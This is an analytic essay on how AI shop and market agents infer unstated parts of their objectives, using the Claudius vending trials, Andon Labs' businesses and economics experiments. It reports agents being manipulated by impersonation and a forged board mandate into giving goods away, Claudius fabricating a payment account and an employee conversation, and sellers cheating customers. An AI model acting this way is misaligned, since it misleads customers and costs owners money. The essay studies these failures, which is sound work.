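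The unresearched quotes could still reflect a problem with the objective. Anthropic blames them on Claudius's "zeal" to respond to its customers, and an agent that cared more about giving a quick, welcome answer than about profit would also skip the research. One could separate the two explanations by putting the purchase price next to every customer request and checking whether the agent still quoted below it. The missing r could explain the part of the loss that came from the size of the order, because Claudius bought a lot of cubes and the prompt did not limit how much of the balance it could put into one fashionable product. The cubes matter more than the other failures because they caused the steepest fall in the shop's net value. Anthropic does not report the loss from each failure, so counting the failures on each side would not show which side lost more money.

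Some of the remaining failures would be mistakes under any objective an owner might plausibly have. A customer offered $100 for a six-pack of Irn-Bru, a Scottish soft drink, when a six-pack cost $15 online in the United States. Claudius replied that it would keep the request in mind for future inventory decisions. The sale would have earned up to $85 before delivery and labor, pleased the customer and put very little money at risk. Profit, goodwill and amusement all favored the sale, so it was the right choice however the owner weighed them.

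The word "popular" in the prompt doesn't explain Claudius's failure to make the sale, even if a very literal reader wouldn't apply it to a soft drink for one customer. Claudius sold metal cubes to order and, at an employee's suggestion, launched a "Custom Concierge" service for pre-orders of specialized items. If it suspected a joke, it could have asked for the money first. An excessive wish to please doesn't explain the failure either, because selling the customer the drink would have pleased him.

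Claudius also sold Coke Zero for $3.00 next to an employee fridge that held the same drink for free, and it continued after a customer pointed this out. Anthropic doesn't say how many cans Claudius sold at that price. The decision was less foolish than it sounds if people bought them anyway, but if nobody did, the cans earned nothing, pleased nobody and took up space that another product could have used. In that case the decision was wrong no matter how profit, customer satisfaction and shelf space are weighted.

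Claudius received payments through Venmo, a payment app, but for a time it told customers to send money to an account it had made up. This mistake harms both the owner and the customer. Including the correct account name in the prompt might have prevented it, but that would have added a fact without changing the objective. The same is true of the episode that began on March 31, 2025, when Claudius invented a conversation with "Sarah", a nonexistent employee of Andon Labs. The next morning, it promised to deliver products in person wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. Anthropic says it does not understand what set this off, but notes that Claudius had discovered somewhat deceptive parts of the setup, such as being told that it was using email when it was using Slack.

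### Instructions in other live businesses

Andon Labs has since put agents in charge of other businesses, and journalists have published some of what it told the agents. These accounts mostly summarize the instructions, so the full prompts may contain more.

| Agent | Result to achieve | Money | Time horizon | Other instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claudius, office shop, 2025 | Generate profits | An opening balance that must not fall below $0 | None | Stock popular products, be concise |
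| Vending agent, *Wall Street Journal* newsroom | Generate a profit | Not reported | Not reported | Order stock and set prices |
| Luna, San Francisco boutique, 2026 | Turn a profit | Spend less than $100,000 | A three-year lease, but no date for the profit | Do whatever it wants with the space |
| Mona, Stockholm café, 2026 | Run the café profitably | A budget of about $21,000 | Not reported | Be friendly and easygoing, work out the operational details |
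| Four radio stations | Turn a profit | $20 each for songs | Forever, as far as the agent knows | Develop a radio personality |

All of the published instructions name profit, but none give it a weight relative to anything else. *Andon launches AI-run store in San Francisco* (Retail Customer Experience, 2026) describes the newsroom agent's task as almost the same as Claudius's. Reporters quickly manipulated the newsroom agent.

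Luna had the widest discretion. According to PYMNTS's *Inside a Retail Store Run Entirely by AI*, Andon Labs told the agent to do whatever it wanted with the space and turn a profit. The $100,000 budget and the three-year lease suggest different horizons. Observer puts the rent at $7,500 a month, or $270,000 over the full lease, so the budget would cover only about 13 months of rent and nothing else. KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco* reports that Luna gave its own horizon, claiming the shop could turn a profit in three months, which the founders considered unlikely.

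Luna also supplied aims that do not appear in its reported instructions. In *On Running a Real Business*, a blog post published under the shop's name, Andon Market, the agent wrote that the real experiment was whether AI can "build something that matters to a neighborhood", and that it would have failed if people cared about the shop only because an AI ran it. The post was a public reply to skeptical comments on an internet forum, so it is better evidence of how Luna presented the shop than of how it weighed a sale. But it shows that an agent can fill in the unstated part of its objective with something grander than a candle shop's owner may have had in mind.

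Luna also wrote in the post that it approved orders, consignment deals and schedule changes without asking, and turned to "the Board" when a tool broke or it was unsure about strategy. It answered "technically yes" to whether it could fire the two employees, but said it wouldn't do so lightly. SFist reports that Andon Labs formally employs them with guaranteed pay, and that the company says nobody's livelihood depends on an AI's judgment alone. The employment contracts therefore partly limited Luna's authority, and someone reading only the prompt would not see that limit.

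Daily Sabah's *Meet Mona* says that Andon Labs told Mona, which runs on Google's Gemini model, to try to run the café profitably, be friendly and easygoing, and figure out the operational details by itself. Naming friendliness as well as profit is a step towards a fuller objective, but a manager choosing between giving a barista the afternoon off and staffing the lunch trade still doesn't know how much profit the owner would give up to have an easygoing manager. The café's best-known mistakes had little to do with this. *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* (Landymore, 2026) reports that Mona ordered 3,000 rubber gloves for a handful of employees, and canned tomatoes that no dish on the menu used. Hanna Petersson of Andon Labs attributed the mistakes to the context window, because the agent forgets placing an order once it drops out of that window.

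The radio prompt is the only one in the table that specifies how long the business will last. Gizmodo quotes it as telling four models, each in charge of its own station, to "turn a profit" and "As far as you know, you will broadcast forever". This sets T but makes δ essential. Without discounting, a station that earns $1 a week forever and one that earns $2 both have an infinite total, so the sum can't rank them. Average weekly profit would rank them, but over an endless run a one-off loss of any size doesn't change the average, so a station could spend years losing money to win listeners and still count as a success.

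The published instructions leave open whether a more explicit prompt would have been enough. Andon Labs' *Safety Report* (2025) offers evidence from seven vending machines in the offices of AI companies and similar firms. The machines had taken more than $14,000 in sales from over 500 people, but none of the agents had made a meaningful profit, even though Andon Labs regularly stepped in to help. The agents commonly gave discounts "while being explicitly instructed not to". Their permitted set A did exclude discounts, so missing text can't explain this mistake. Andon Labs also found that reminding an agent of its profit goal helped counterbalance customers' requests. The instructions already included that goal, so the reminder must have helped by making it more prominent. This finding comes from the company's experience rather than a controlled comparison.

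It was just as hard to specify in words who may give the agents orders. Slack showed the agents only users' names, so pranksters copied an Andon Labs employee's profile and persuaded an agent to agree to sell MacBooks for $5 each. An instruction to obey only Andon Labs staff would have made the trick easier. No order went through, because a person had to approve the final purchase. Another agent set up its own board of directors and appointed a trusted customer as chairman.

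One customer gave the agent a rival objective by asking it to put a "trust" score and a "business" score in every message. Andon Labs thought the agent, which ran on Claude Sonnet 4, was far more focused on those scores than on profit. During a "Happy Hour" promotion, it sold another customer $50,000 of store credit for $1,000 and then let him pay the $1,000 out of the credit. It also agreed to sell a Tesla Cybertruck for $1.

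After a customer questioned the promotion's finances, the agent asked Andon Labs for guidance on "how to balance customer relationships vs financial viability". This was a request for the missing g, and it would have been sensible if the decision were a close one, such as whether to give a $10 discount. But the agent estimated that the promised goods would cost $493,345 against revenue of $40. To justify filling the orders, the owner would have had to value the goodwill at more than $12,000 for every dollar customers paid, so the agent did not need a more precise objective to see that it should cancel them.

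## How a model fills in an objective that is only partly stated

When a customer asks for a discount, a shop agent has to answer even if its owner never wrote down what goodwill is worth, and either answer puts some value on goodwill. We can describe the process in three steps. The model reads the text in front of it, which includes the system prompt, any role the prompt assigns, and the messages that have arrived since. It infers what the person it works for probably wants, and then it acts on that inference. Sometimes the model writes out its reasoning about the owner's wishes. When it just replies, the "inference" is only our way of describing how its replies vary with the text.

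Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, found signs of the middle step in research agents, which search the web and write long reports. They made questions from three benchmarks less specific by removing the scope (such as a period or a country), replacing technical terms with vague ones, or removing the asker's preferences about the answer. Then they checked whether the words in each search query came from the question, from earlier searches or from documents the agent had already found. When a question had less detail, a smaller share of the words came from the question and a larger share came from none of these sources. The researchers attribute the words from none of these sources to what the model learned in training.

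The resulting reports cited their sources as accurately as before but covered less of what the asker had originally wanted. Removing scope or technical terms reduced coverage the most. Removing preferences reduced it less, often by an amount that was not statistically significant. This counts mildly against the hypothesis, since a deleted preference is the closest of the three to a missing weight in a shop's objective. But the result may not carry over to pricing, because a long report can satisfy several possible preferences at once and a price can't.

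### Instructions as evidence about the objective

In an assistance game, a person and a machine are both scored on how well they meet the person's objective, but only the person knows what it is. Dylan Hadfield-Menell and other researchers at Berkeley introduced the idea in 2016 under the name cooperative inverse reinforcement learning. The machine scores better if it learns what the person wants, so it has a reason to watch her, ask her questions and avoid drastic steps while it is unsure.

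*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) applies this to a person who has tried to write her objective down. In its example, Alice programs a robot to reach a target quickly and to prefer dirt paths to grass. She never thinks about lava, so her instructions give it no penalty. A robot that takes the instructions as the complete objective drives through the lava. The robot proposed in the paper treats them as evidence of what Alice wants, and interprets them in light of the places she had in mind when she wrote them.

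Let w be a possible true objective, i the instruction, and c the circumstances the writer was thinking of. Then

P(w | i, c) ∝ P(i | w, c) × P(w),

where P(w) is how plausible the objective was before the robot read anything. The other factor is the probability that someone with objective w would write i:

P(i | w, c) ∝ exp(β × V),

where V is how well, judged by w, a robot following i would do in c. The number β measures how good the writer is at choosing instructions. If β is zero, she might have written anything, and the robot learns nothing from her words.

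Alice's test grounds contained no lava. An objective that forbids lava would have produced the same behavior there as one that ignores it, so her instruction supports both equally. This leaves the robot uncertain how she feels about lava. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues combined this uncertainty with a cautious planner, which avoids places that the plausible objectives value differently, and their robot went around the lava.

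This calculation is a standard for good inference, not a description of what happens inside a language model, since nobody programmed a shop agent to do it. If the owner never thought about a case, her instruction can't distinguish between objectives that differ only in that case. The unstated terms must then come from P(w), which a language model gets from training.

### A request for 25% off

An item costs the shop $10 and lists at $15. A customer asks for 25% off, which would lower the price to $11.25. If the agent refuses, the customer buys at full price with probability 0.6.

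| Answer | Shop's average profit | Customer's saving |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse | 0.6 × $5 = $3.00 | $0 |
| Agree | $1.25 | $3.75 |

An agent that cares only about profit refuses. Now suppose the agent values each dollar the customer saves at λ dollars of profit. This λ is its implied weight on customer savings, the importance its choices show it gives them. Agreeing is worth 1.25 + 3.75λ, so the agent agrees when

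λ > 1.75 / 3.75 ≈ 0.47.

An agent with a λ of 0.5 agrees, and its arithmetic is correct throughout. The owner loses $1.75 on average each time.

The $3.75 figure slightly overstates the benefit of the discount. A customer who would not have bought at $15 values the item at less than $15, so he gains less than $3.75 from the lower price. Depending on how much less such customers gain, the average gain is between $2.25 and $3.75, and the threshold is between 0.47 and 0.78. We keep $3.75 because it is simpler.

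Chen and colleagues fitted utility functions to the results of their budgeting experiment. These imply that, when both sides had the same amount, GPT-3.5 weighted a stranger's dollar at about 0.95 of its own, while human subjects weighted it at about 0.36. The threshold falls between these two values. The comparison is loose because the model was dividing its own money.

A mistaken belief can lead to the same answer as a generous weight. Writing q for the probability that the customer pays full price, m for the $5 margin and d for the $3.75 discount, the threshold is

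1 – (1 – q) × m/d.

At q = 0.25 this is zero, and for any lower q the discount raises expected profit. An agent with no interest in the customer's savings will therefore agree to the discount if it believes he is very unlikely to pay $15. Its log of discounts would look just like the generous agent's, so estimating weights from logs also requires knowing what the agent believed.

The agent may also be unsure of the owner's λ, so two careful agents could easily read the same prompt and disagree about this customer. Suppose two kinds of owner might write "generate profits". One values customers' savings at zero, and the other runs the shop as a perk for colleagues and values them at 0.8 of profit. If the agent gives the second kind a 60% chance, the average weight is 0.48, and agreeing is only just the right choice. Both owners would want the same behavior on an ordinary day when nobody haggles,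 so if they had such a day in mind, the wording is no evidence of which one wrote it. But if the perk owner is only half as likely to choose those words, her probability falls from 60% to 43% and the average weight to 0.34, and the agent should refuse.

### Defaults when two goals conflict

In *EconEvals*, Fish, Shephard and colleagues (2025) use what they call litmus tests to measure how models weigh two goals that a prompt names but doesn't rank. In one test, a model assigns four workers to tasks over 30 periods for a company. Pay depends on the size of the task, while revenue also depends on the worker's productivity, so the company earns most by always giving the largest tasks to the most productive worker. Equalizing pay costs about 30% of the maximum revenue. The system prompt states that revenue and equal pay are conflicting goals and gives no guidance on how to weigh them.

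A score of 0 means the model chose equal pay, and 1 means it chose revenue. Fifteen of the sixteen models, released between May 2024 and November 2025, scored below 0.35. GPT-4.1 scored 0.00, Claude 4.5 Opus 0.01 and GPT-5 0.23. The exception was Gemini 3 Pro Preview, at 0.69. If an owner wrote the same two goals into a prompt, Gemini 3 Pro Preview would produce a very different company from the other fifteen models, even though the owner hadn't chosen that difference.

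Fish and colleagues also ran the task with a single goal to check that the models could do it. When the prompt asked only for revenue, or only for equal pay, nearly all of them came close to the best possible result. GPT-4.1's combined score was 0.95, which it could have reached only by collecting about 90% or more of the possible revenue in the revenue runs. The model that gave up everything for equality when the prompt mentioned equality gave up little for it when the prompt named only revenue. This counts against the view that models bring a strong concern for other people to every task, because a shop prompt that names only profit resembles the revenue-only prompt. However, customers write to the model and ask for more, which the workers in the experiment could not do.

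Some models had no stable default. Claude 4.1 Opus ended each run either below 0.4 or above 0.8, so the same instruction from the owner sometimes led to egalitarian behavior and sometimes to something close to revenue maximization.

In the other main test, models chose for a user between $100 now and a larger sum later. The implied annual interest rates ran from 3.8% for GPT-5 mini to 11.4% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. At those rates, GPT-5 mini would wait a year for $108, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet would take the $100 now. These rates imply values for the discount factor δ, which the shop prompts left out. That is probably the least harmful of their omissions. Even at 11.4%, a dollar of profit six months away is worth roughly 95 cents today, so differences in patience this small could not explain free snacks.

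Fish and colleagues advise using the scores to compare models, and they don't conclude that Gemini 3 Pro Preview would favor efficiency everywhere. They do find that the ordering carries over to some extent. Across companies, American raters perceived a stronger slant towards the US Democratic party in models that leaned further towards equal pay.

### How often the guess is right

Weights are hard to mark as right or wrong, but many unwritten requirements are simple enough to check. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *What Prompts Don't Say*, collected 60 plausible requirements for explaining code, giving travel advice and writing product descriptions. Each prompt stated only some of the requirements, and the researchers checked whether the output also met the rest. They counted a requirement as guessed if the model met it more than 98% of the time without being told.

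The models guessed 41.1% of the unwritten requirements. They did best on format, at 70.7%, perhaps because nearly everyone wants a summary at the top and companies train models to provide one. They guessed 22.9% of conditional requirements, which apply only in certain cases, such as giving a warning about the weather. Most of what a shopkeeper needs to know about discounts is conditional, such as giving one to a customer who would otherwise leave and refusing one to a customer who would pay full price.

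When a requirement was unwritten, a model's success at meeting it varied more than twice as much from one prompt to another as when it was written down, and updates to the model were almost twice as likely to cause a large drop. After one update between two versions of GPT-4o, the model was 48% less likely to produce output that a reader could skim. An owner who relied on the old default would have had no warning. But writing everything down made prompts longer, and accuracy fell by as much as 19% as prompts grew, particularly for smaller models.

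The models tested were GPT-4o, o3-mini and Llama models, all now old. The stronger ones guessed somewhat better, and current models probably do better still. But even a better model would only be guessing what most people want, and the owner of a particular fridge may want something different.

### Helpfulness training as a source of the weight

Anthropic suspects that helpfulness training made the shopkeeper too generous, but its evidence is mostly anecdotal. The best evidence in its account is indirect. In the second phase, Anthropic gave the shopkeeper a manager, a second agent built on the same model, and the manager approved requests for lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it denied them. A disposition in the shared model would explain this, but we still wouldn't know which part of the training produced that disposition.

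The litmus test results are consistent with the conjecture, but also with other explanations. Models from different companies are trained on much of the same text, so the large differences between them, and between Gemini 3 Pro Preview and its predecessors, suggest that companies' own training choices matter. A direct test would compare how the same model runs the shop before and after its training as an assistant. Anthropic's report on the shop doesn't include this comparison.

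The conjecture also covers two mechanisms. Training might have given the model a fixed preference for pleasing people, which amounts to a high λ. Or it might have taught the model to treat whoever is writing to it as the person whose wishes count, in which case a model serving customers in a shop would confuse the customer with the principal.

The two mechanisms predict different behavior. An agent with a fixed taste for pleasing people should be generous from its first day and volunteer bargains. An agent that mistakes customers for principals should do as they ask, even when the request has nothing to do with generosity. Anthropic's staff persuaded the shopkeeper to end all its messages with a particular emoji or sign-off, which slightly favors the second mechanism because the request didn't save anyone money. The mechanism also matters for the remedy. An owner could correct a high λ by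 stating the right one, but an agent that confuses its principals will accept a new λ from the next customer who proposes it.

### Asking instead of guessing

The agent in the discount example could also ask the owner. Without asking, its best choice is to agree, which averages $3.05 by the owner's standard, given its 60% guess. If it asked first, it would refuse for the profit owner ($3.00) and agree for the perk owner ($4.25), for an average of $3.75. Asking is worth 70 cents on this sale, and the answer applies to every later discount request. Anthropic's shopkeeper had an easy way to ask, since, according to its prompt, Andon Labs would answer questions for free.

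Models tend not to ask for clarification. *Knowing but Not Showing* (Su and Cardie, 2026) found that models often recognize an ambiguous question when told to judge whether it is ambiguous, but overwhelmingly answer it directly when simply asked it. Giving them relevant documents made them even less likely to ask. In Wen and colleagues' experiment, agents given an incomplete question most often showed no sign of noticing. Those that did notice usually stated an assumption and carried on. In three of the four conditions, their reports lost more quality than those of agents that hadn't noticed, perhaps because the gaps that agents notice are the serious ones.

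For agents that take actions, the timing of a question matters as well. In *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026) gave agents incomplete tasks and then supplied the missing information at a set point in the work. On one benchmark of short tasks with software tools, agents that never learned the goal had a 0.40 chance of succeeding at least once in three attempts. Learning it a tenth of the way through raised this chance to 0.78, almost as high as knowing it from the start, but learning it halfway through raised it only to 0.44.

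They also let three models decide when to ask, in 300 sessions of simulated office work. GPT-5.2 asked at least once in 52% of sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23%, and Gemini 3 Flash in none. When they did ask, GPT-5.2 was on average 43% of the way through and Claude Sonnet 4.5 was 50%. A late answer is more useful in a shop than in these tasks, because each discount is a new decision, but it doesn't help with promises already made. When the vending agent asked Andon Labs how to balance customer relationships against financial viability, it had already agreed to the sales it was asking about.

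Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AgentAbstain*, found the same order of events in a controlled test. They built 263 pairs of tasks. The agent should act in one version of each pair, but a single change in the other means it should refuse or ask for clarification. An agent that always acts or always refuses therefore gets no pair right. The best of 17 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got 59.5% of pairs right, and 13 models got fewer than half right. Some agents objected only after taking an irreversible step, such as cancelling a customer's flight before noticing that the rebooking instructions contradicted each other. Models that were better at the tasks were not reliably better at refusing or asking for clarification when they should.

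Telling a model to ask clarifying questions does not seem to be enough. Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, report that models prompted to ask either did so for every query or asked questions too vague to recover the missing information. They propose instead training models with one reward for asking only when a question is ambiguous and another for asking something whose answer helps. There is some evidence that a product can ask when it needs to. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports Anthropic data showing that the company's coding agent, Claude Code, pauses to ask questions during complex tasks more often than its users interrupt it. However, a programmer using Claude Code is clearly the principal and has usually given the agent a fairly definite job.

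### The newsroom and its forged mission

If the model doesn't ask its owner, the other people writing to it will supply their own objectives. In mid-November 2025, Anthropic lent its shopkeeper, Claudius, to the *Wall Street Journal*. Joanna Stern, the newspaper's technology columnist, ran the trial (WBUR, *Letting an AI bot run a vending machine*, 2025), and the Greek newspaper To Vima republished her account. The system prompt again told Claudius to generate profits by stocking popular products, but the business was bankrupt within three weeks.

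At first only a handful of colleagues were in the Slack channel, and Claudius stuck to the rules. Then Stern opened the channel to nearly 70 journalists. Katherine Long, an investigative reporter, used more than 140 messages to persuade Claudius that it was a Soviet vending machine from 1962 in the basement of Moscow State University. Claudius announced an "Ultra-Capitalist Free-for-All", which was supposed to last a day. Rob Barry, the director of data journalism, then told it that it was violating a company rule about disclosing someone's identity in the chat and had to stop charging. The rule was fake, but Claudius cut every price to zero. It also approved purchases of a PlayStation 5, a live fish and bottles of wine, gave them all away, and ended up more than $1,000 in the red.

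Claudius became more lenient as the messages accumulated. This fits better with an agent that takes its instructions from whoever is writing than with one that puts a fixed, high weight on customers' savings, which should have been lenient with the first few colleagues too.

After a week, Anthropic replaced this version with one that ran on a newer model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, under a manager agent called Seymour Cash. For a while Claudius turned down requests for lower prices. Then Long produced a PDF supposedly proving that the shop was a public-benefit corporation with a duty to provide "fun, joy and excitement" to the newspaper's staff. She added fake notes of a board meeting at which the directors had suspended Seymour's power to approve things and temporarily halted all for-profit vending. Claudius told Seymour, and after the two agents discussed it, Seymour accepted the board's decision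 and everything was free again.

The staff did present the agents with a new mission, but Stern's account doesn't establish that the agents adopted it. The board notes contained an order to stop selling for profit, and an agent that still considered profit its purpose might obey its board. Barry's rule worked the same way. He said that charging for goods was forbidden, but didn't claim that the shop had a different goal. The staff changed which actions were permitted and whose orders counted. They may also have changed how much weight the objective gave to the staff's amusement, which the prompt had left blank.

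Long's documents were very weak evidence of what the owner wanted. A reporter who wanted free snacks would produce the same PDF whether or not the shop was a public-benefit corporation, so it should hardly have changed anyone's estimate. The system prompt came from the people who ran the shop, so it should have counted for much more. Seymour consulted Claudius about the coup, but both agents ran on the same underlying model, so Claudius had the same blind spots.

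Anthropic and Andon Labs suggested that Claudius might have unraveled because its context window filled up. A model can more easily lose track of its goals and guardrails as instructions, conversations and history accumulate. If so, the agent was giving its profit goal too little weight to resist the forged papers, but had not replaced it with another goal. Logan Graham, who heads the Anthropic team behind the project, also told Stern that this model had fewer guardrails than the ones Anthropic's customers use. Showing the same PDF to an agent with a nearly empty context window would help test the context explanation. If that agent still gave everything away, an overloaded context could not be the reason.

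## Experiments that change the stated objective and keep the model the same

We can't tell from the newsroom trial how much of Claudius's generosity came from its instructions, because the crowd, the forged papers, the length of the conversation and eventually the model all changed within a few weeks. In a laboratory, researchers can keep the model and the situation fixed and change a line of the prompt. One experiment did this with an assistant's judgment of a safety warning. Others did it with decisions about repairs, prices and offers of money, where the agent's choice determines who gains and who loses.

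### A market in which sellers can cheat

Erlei and Meub (2026), in *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries*, simulated a market for credence goods. These are services, such as car repairs, that the seller understands better than the customer, who may not know even afterwards whether the work was necessary. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 played every role. Four sellers competed for four customers. Each customer had a small or a big problem with equal probability, and only the sellers could tell which. A cheap repair cost the seller $2 and fixed only small problems, while an expensive repair cost $6 and fixed both kinds. A customer gained $10 if the repair worked and nothing if it didn't. A customer who stayed out of the market received $1.60.

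Suppose a seller has posted prices of $5 for the cheap repair and $7 for the expensive one, and a customer arrives with a big problem. If the seller does the expensive repair, it earns $1 and the customer gains $3. If it does the cheap repair and bills for the expensive one, it earns $5, and the customer loses $7 and still has the problem. Doing the inadequate repair is undertreatment, and billing for the expensive one is overcharging. A seller can also overtreat by doing the expensive repair on a small problem.

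The sellers' prompts differed in one line. In it, Erlei and Meub told own-payoff sellers that their only objective was to maximize their own payoff, fairness sellers that they cared only about fairness between themselves and the customer, and joint-payoff sellers that their only objective was the seller and customer's total payoff. They left the line blank for uninstructed sellers. They took the technique from *Large Language Models as Simulated Economic Agents*, which proposed giving a model money, information and preferences, as economists do with their textbook rational person, and observing what it does.

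Erlei and Meub combined the four versions with three sets of rules and ran 50 one-round markets for each of the 12 combinations, 600 in total. Under one set of rules, sellers could do and charge what they liked. Under verifiability, a seller had to charge for the repair it had actually done, and under liability it had to fix the problem. The table gives sellers' average posted prices, with the cheap repair first.

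| Sellers | No rules | Verifiability | Liability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uninstructed | $5, $8 | $4, $7 | $8, $8 |
| Own payoff | $5, $7 | $5, $9 | $8, $8 |
| Fairness | $4, $8 | $6, $8 | $6, $8 |
| Joint payoff | $2, $6 | $2, $3 | $2, $6 |

Without rules, uninstructed and own-payoff sellers always planned to do the cheap repair and charge the expensive price. Fairness and joint-payoff sellers hardly cheated, apart from some overtreatment by the fairness sellers. Only the line about other people's payoffs therefore changed the sellers' conduct.

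The own-payoff sellers knew their objective but pursued it poorly. A customer who expects a cheap repair at the expensive price gets $10 half of the time, which is worth $5 on average, and will come only if $5 minus that price beats $1.60. With whole-dollar prices, the seller can charge at most $3, which would earn it $1 per customer. The own-payoff sellers posted $7, no customers came, and they earned nothing. GPT-5.1 had answered all the comprehension questions correctly and knew its goal, so this looks like a failure of strategy, which makes it part of the skill gap.

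When sellers were liable, every customer entered the market, whatever the sellers' objective. Sellers with no instructions and sellers given their own payoff as the objective still overcharged, but a customer who was sure of a working repair gained $2 even at a price of $8. For an owner, a limit on what an agent may do can therefore matter as much as the agent's objective.

### Sixteen rounds of the same market

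Erlei and Meub then let the same sellers and customers meet for 16 rounds, with 15 markets for each combination. They dropped liability, which had already solved the customers' problem, and added a version in which customers could recognize sellers from earlier rounds. Each agent saw its own past prices, choices and earnings. Prices soon fell and most customers began to buy.

The next table covers the markets with no rules and no recognition. The human results come from Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter (2011), whose experiment used nearly the same setup.

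| Sellers | Average price paid | Undertreatment | Overcharging | Seller's profit per round | Customer's profit per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human subjects | $5.35 | 73% | 79% | $2.36 | $1.21 |
| Uninstructed | $4.66 | 99.8% | 61.5% | $2.04 | $1.61 |
| Own payoff | $3.95 | 100% | 99.4% | $1.31 | $2.50 |
| Fairness | $4.37 | 1.7% | 3.8% | –$0.01 | $5.55 |
| Joint payoff | $3.43 | 6.4% | 7.1% | –$0.82 | $6.23 |

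Uninstructed sellers undertreated customers more often than people did. Their overcharging rate of 61.5% was lower than that of own-payoff sellers, but Erlei and Meub, in a separate analysis of what the sellers intended, describe overcharging by uninstructed sellers as nearly universal. Recognition cut undertreatment by uninstructed sellers from 99.8% to 86.7%, while own-payoff sellers continued to undertreat every time.

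These results count against the idea that a model without instructions is generous everywhere. Older models gave that idea some support: *Decoding GPT's hidden "rationality" of cooperation* (Bauer, Liebich and colleagues, 2023) found that GPT cooperated more than people did and seemed to aim at the highest total welfare. The difference could come from the newer model or from the different game, and nobody has run both models in both settings. The new results do fit the workers-and-tasks experiment in *EconEvals*, in which models gave up much revenue for equal pay only when the prompt mentioned equality.

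Prompts with a blank objective line still contained hints about the objective. Every seller's prompt included the advice to "Find a strategy to play this game yourself and plan ahead", and in the markets without liability it also included a reminder that the seller had no legal duty to solve the customer's problem. Both suggest a game to be won. The neutral labels "Player A" and "Player B" removed any influence a word like "customer" might have had. An agent whose prompt asks it to stock popular products for its colleagues gets different hints, so the experiment shows that GPT-5.1 will cheat by default as a player in a game, but not how it would behave by default as a shopkeeper.

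### Why the profit instruction earned less

Own-payoff sellers earned less than uninstructed sellers in all four versions of the 16-round market. Without rules, they earned $1.31 per round against $2.04 for uninstructed sellers, or $1.57 against $2.17 if customers could recognize sellers. Under verifiability, they earned $0.54 against $0.69, or $0.85 against $0.87 with recognition. The estimated objective gap would be negative if we used the uninstructed sellers' profit as V_loose and the own-payoff sellers' profit as V_full.

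Competition probably explains this. All four sellers in a market received the same line, so an instruction that made each of them compete harder could reduce everyone's earnings. In the market without rules, standard theory predicts that selfish sellers will undercut one another until each earns about $1 per round, and the own-payoff sellers came closer to that than the uninstructed ones did. This doesn't tell an owner how the line would affect her earnings if her competitors didn't use it. Testing that would require giving the line to one seller and leaving the other three uninstructed.

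Under verifiability, sellers instructed to aim for fairness earned the most, at $0.85 per round when customers couldn't recognize them and $1.15 when they could. An owner interested only in money would have done better in that market if all the sellers had ignored money and aimed for fairness. But fairness isn't a good proxy for profit. Without rules, sellers given the same instruction earned roughly nothing, or $0.93 per round if customers could recognize them, while uninstructed sellers earned more than $2 in both cases.

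The joint-payoff sellers show how an owner can lose money when a seller gives the customer's payoff the same weight as its own, which is λ = 1 in the discount example. The price of a repair only moves money from the customer to the seller, so it cancels out of the total, and a seller that maximizes the total has no reason to avoid a loss. Over 16 rounds, the four sellers in a market lost about $60 between them, and the four customers gained about $405. Of all the sellers, these most resemble the agents that gave away tungsten cubes, and they needed an explicit instruction to behave that way.

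At the average prices fairness sellers posted in the single-round market, $4 and $8, an honest repair of a small problem leaves the seller $2 ahead and the customer $6 ahead. If the seller does the unnecessary expensive repair instead, both end up $2 ahead, which is equal but wastes $4. Overtreatment by fairness sellers rose sharply in the 16-round markets, and Erlei and Meub connect it to attempts to reduce the difference in payoffs. A customer would call this cheating, but it follows from the stated objective. The sellers still did not achieve equality, since their customers received almost all of the gains.

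### A role against a table of payoffs

An owner may give an agent an identity as well as a goal, as Anthropic did when it called Claudius the owner of a vending machine. In *When Identity Overrides Incentives*, Manoranjan and Gaikwad (2026) tested whether agents follow the identity or the payoffs when the two conflict. Their agents played an industrialist, a government, an environmental activist and a citizens' coalition. Each chose between two actions, such as polluting or investing in clean production, without seeing the others' choices.

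Success meant that the four choices formed a Nash equilibrium, in which no player could have gained by changing only its own choice. In 41 of the 53 scenarios, it was an equilibrium for all four players to act for the environment. In the other 12, the equilibrium was for the industrialist to pollute, the government not to regulate, the activist not to campaign and the citizens to buy cheap goods. In one of these 12, a debt crisis, the industrialist gets between 9.5 and 15 from polluting and between –0.5 and 3 from clean production, so polluting is clearly better for it whatever the others do.

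Manoranjan and Gaikwad ran every scenario five times under each of four conditions. Each agent either had a description of its role or was an anonymous player, and either saw the payoffs for all 16 combinations of choices or had to infer them from a story. In the pollution scenarios, agents that had roles and saw the payoffs reached the equilibrium in none of the 60 games per model. When the agents were anonymous and saw the payoffs, Qwen-32B reached it in 90% of games and Qwen-7B in 65%. Llama-8B and Mistral-7B never reached it under any condition.

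The payoff table probably failed to bring agents with roles to the equilibrium because a role is itself a partly stated objective. The activist's description included the warning that "silence risks losing momentum", while the table rewarded silence. The printed role prompts don't tell the agent whether to prioritize the role or the payoffs, but the prompt for anonymous players includes the instruction "Choose an action based on the payoff information provided". Removing the role therefore also added an objective, and the experiment can't separate the effects of the two changes. The paper's appendix also describes all agents that saw the payoffs as having instructions to look for an equilibrium, but the printed role prompts contain no such instructions.

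One of Manoranjan and Gaikwad's rewordings kept the role but made the numerical payoff the "primary objective" and reduced the role to a matter of style. They report only that their seven wordings produced an average of 2.2 to 2.4 different outcomes per scenario, so the effect of this particular wording can't be determined from that result.

The payoff tables influenced agents with roles, although the equilibrium rate does not show this. An equilibrium requires all four agents to choose correctly, so a single campaigning activist can prevent one. When agents with roles could not see the payoffs, all four chose the environmental action in 28% to 58% of the pollution games, depending on the model. When they could see the payoffs, this never happened. Some agents evidently switched, but never all four in the same game. In one of the paper's examples, an industrialist played by Qwen-7B with both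 a role and a table chose to pollute and cited the high payoffs.

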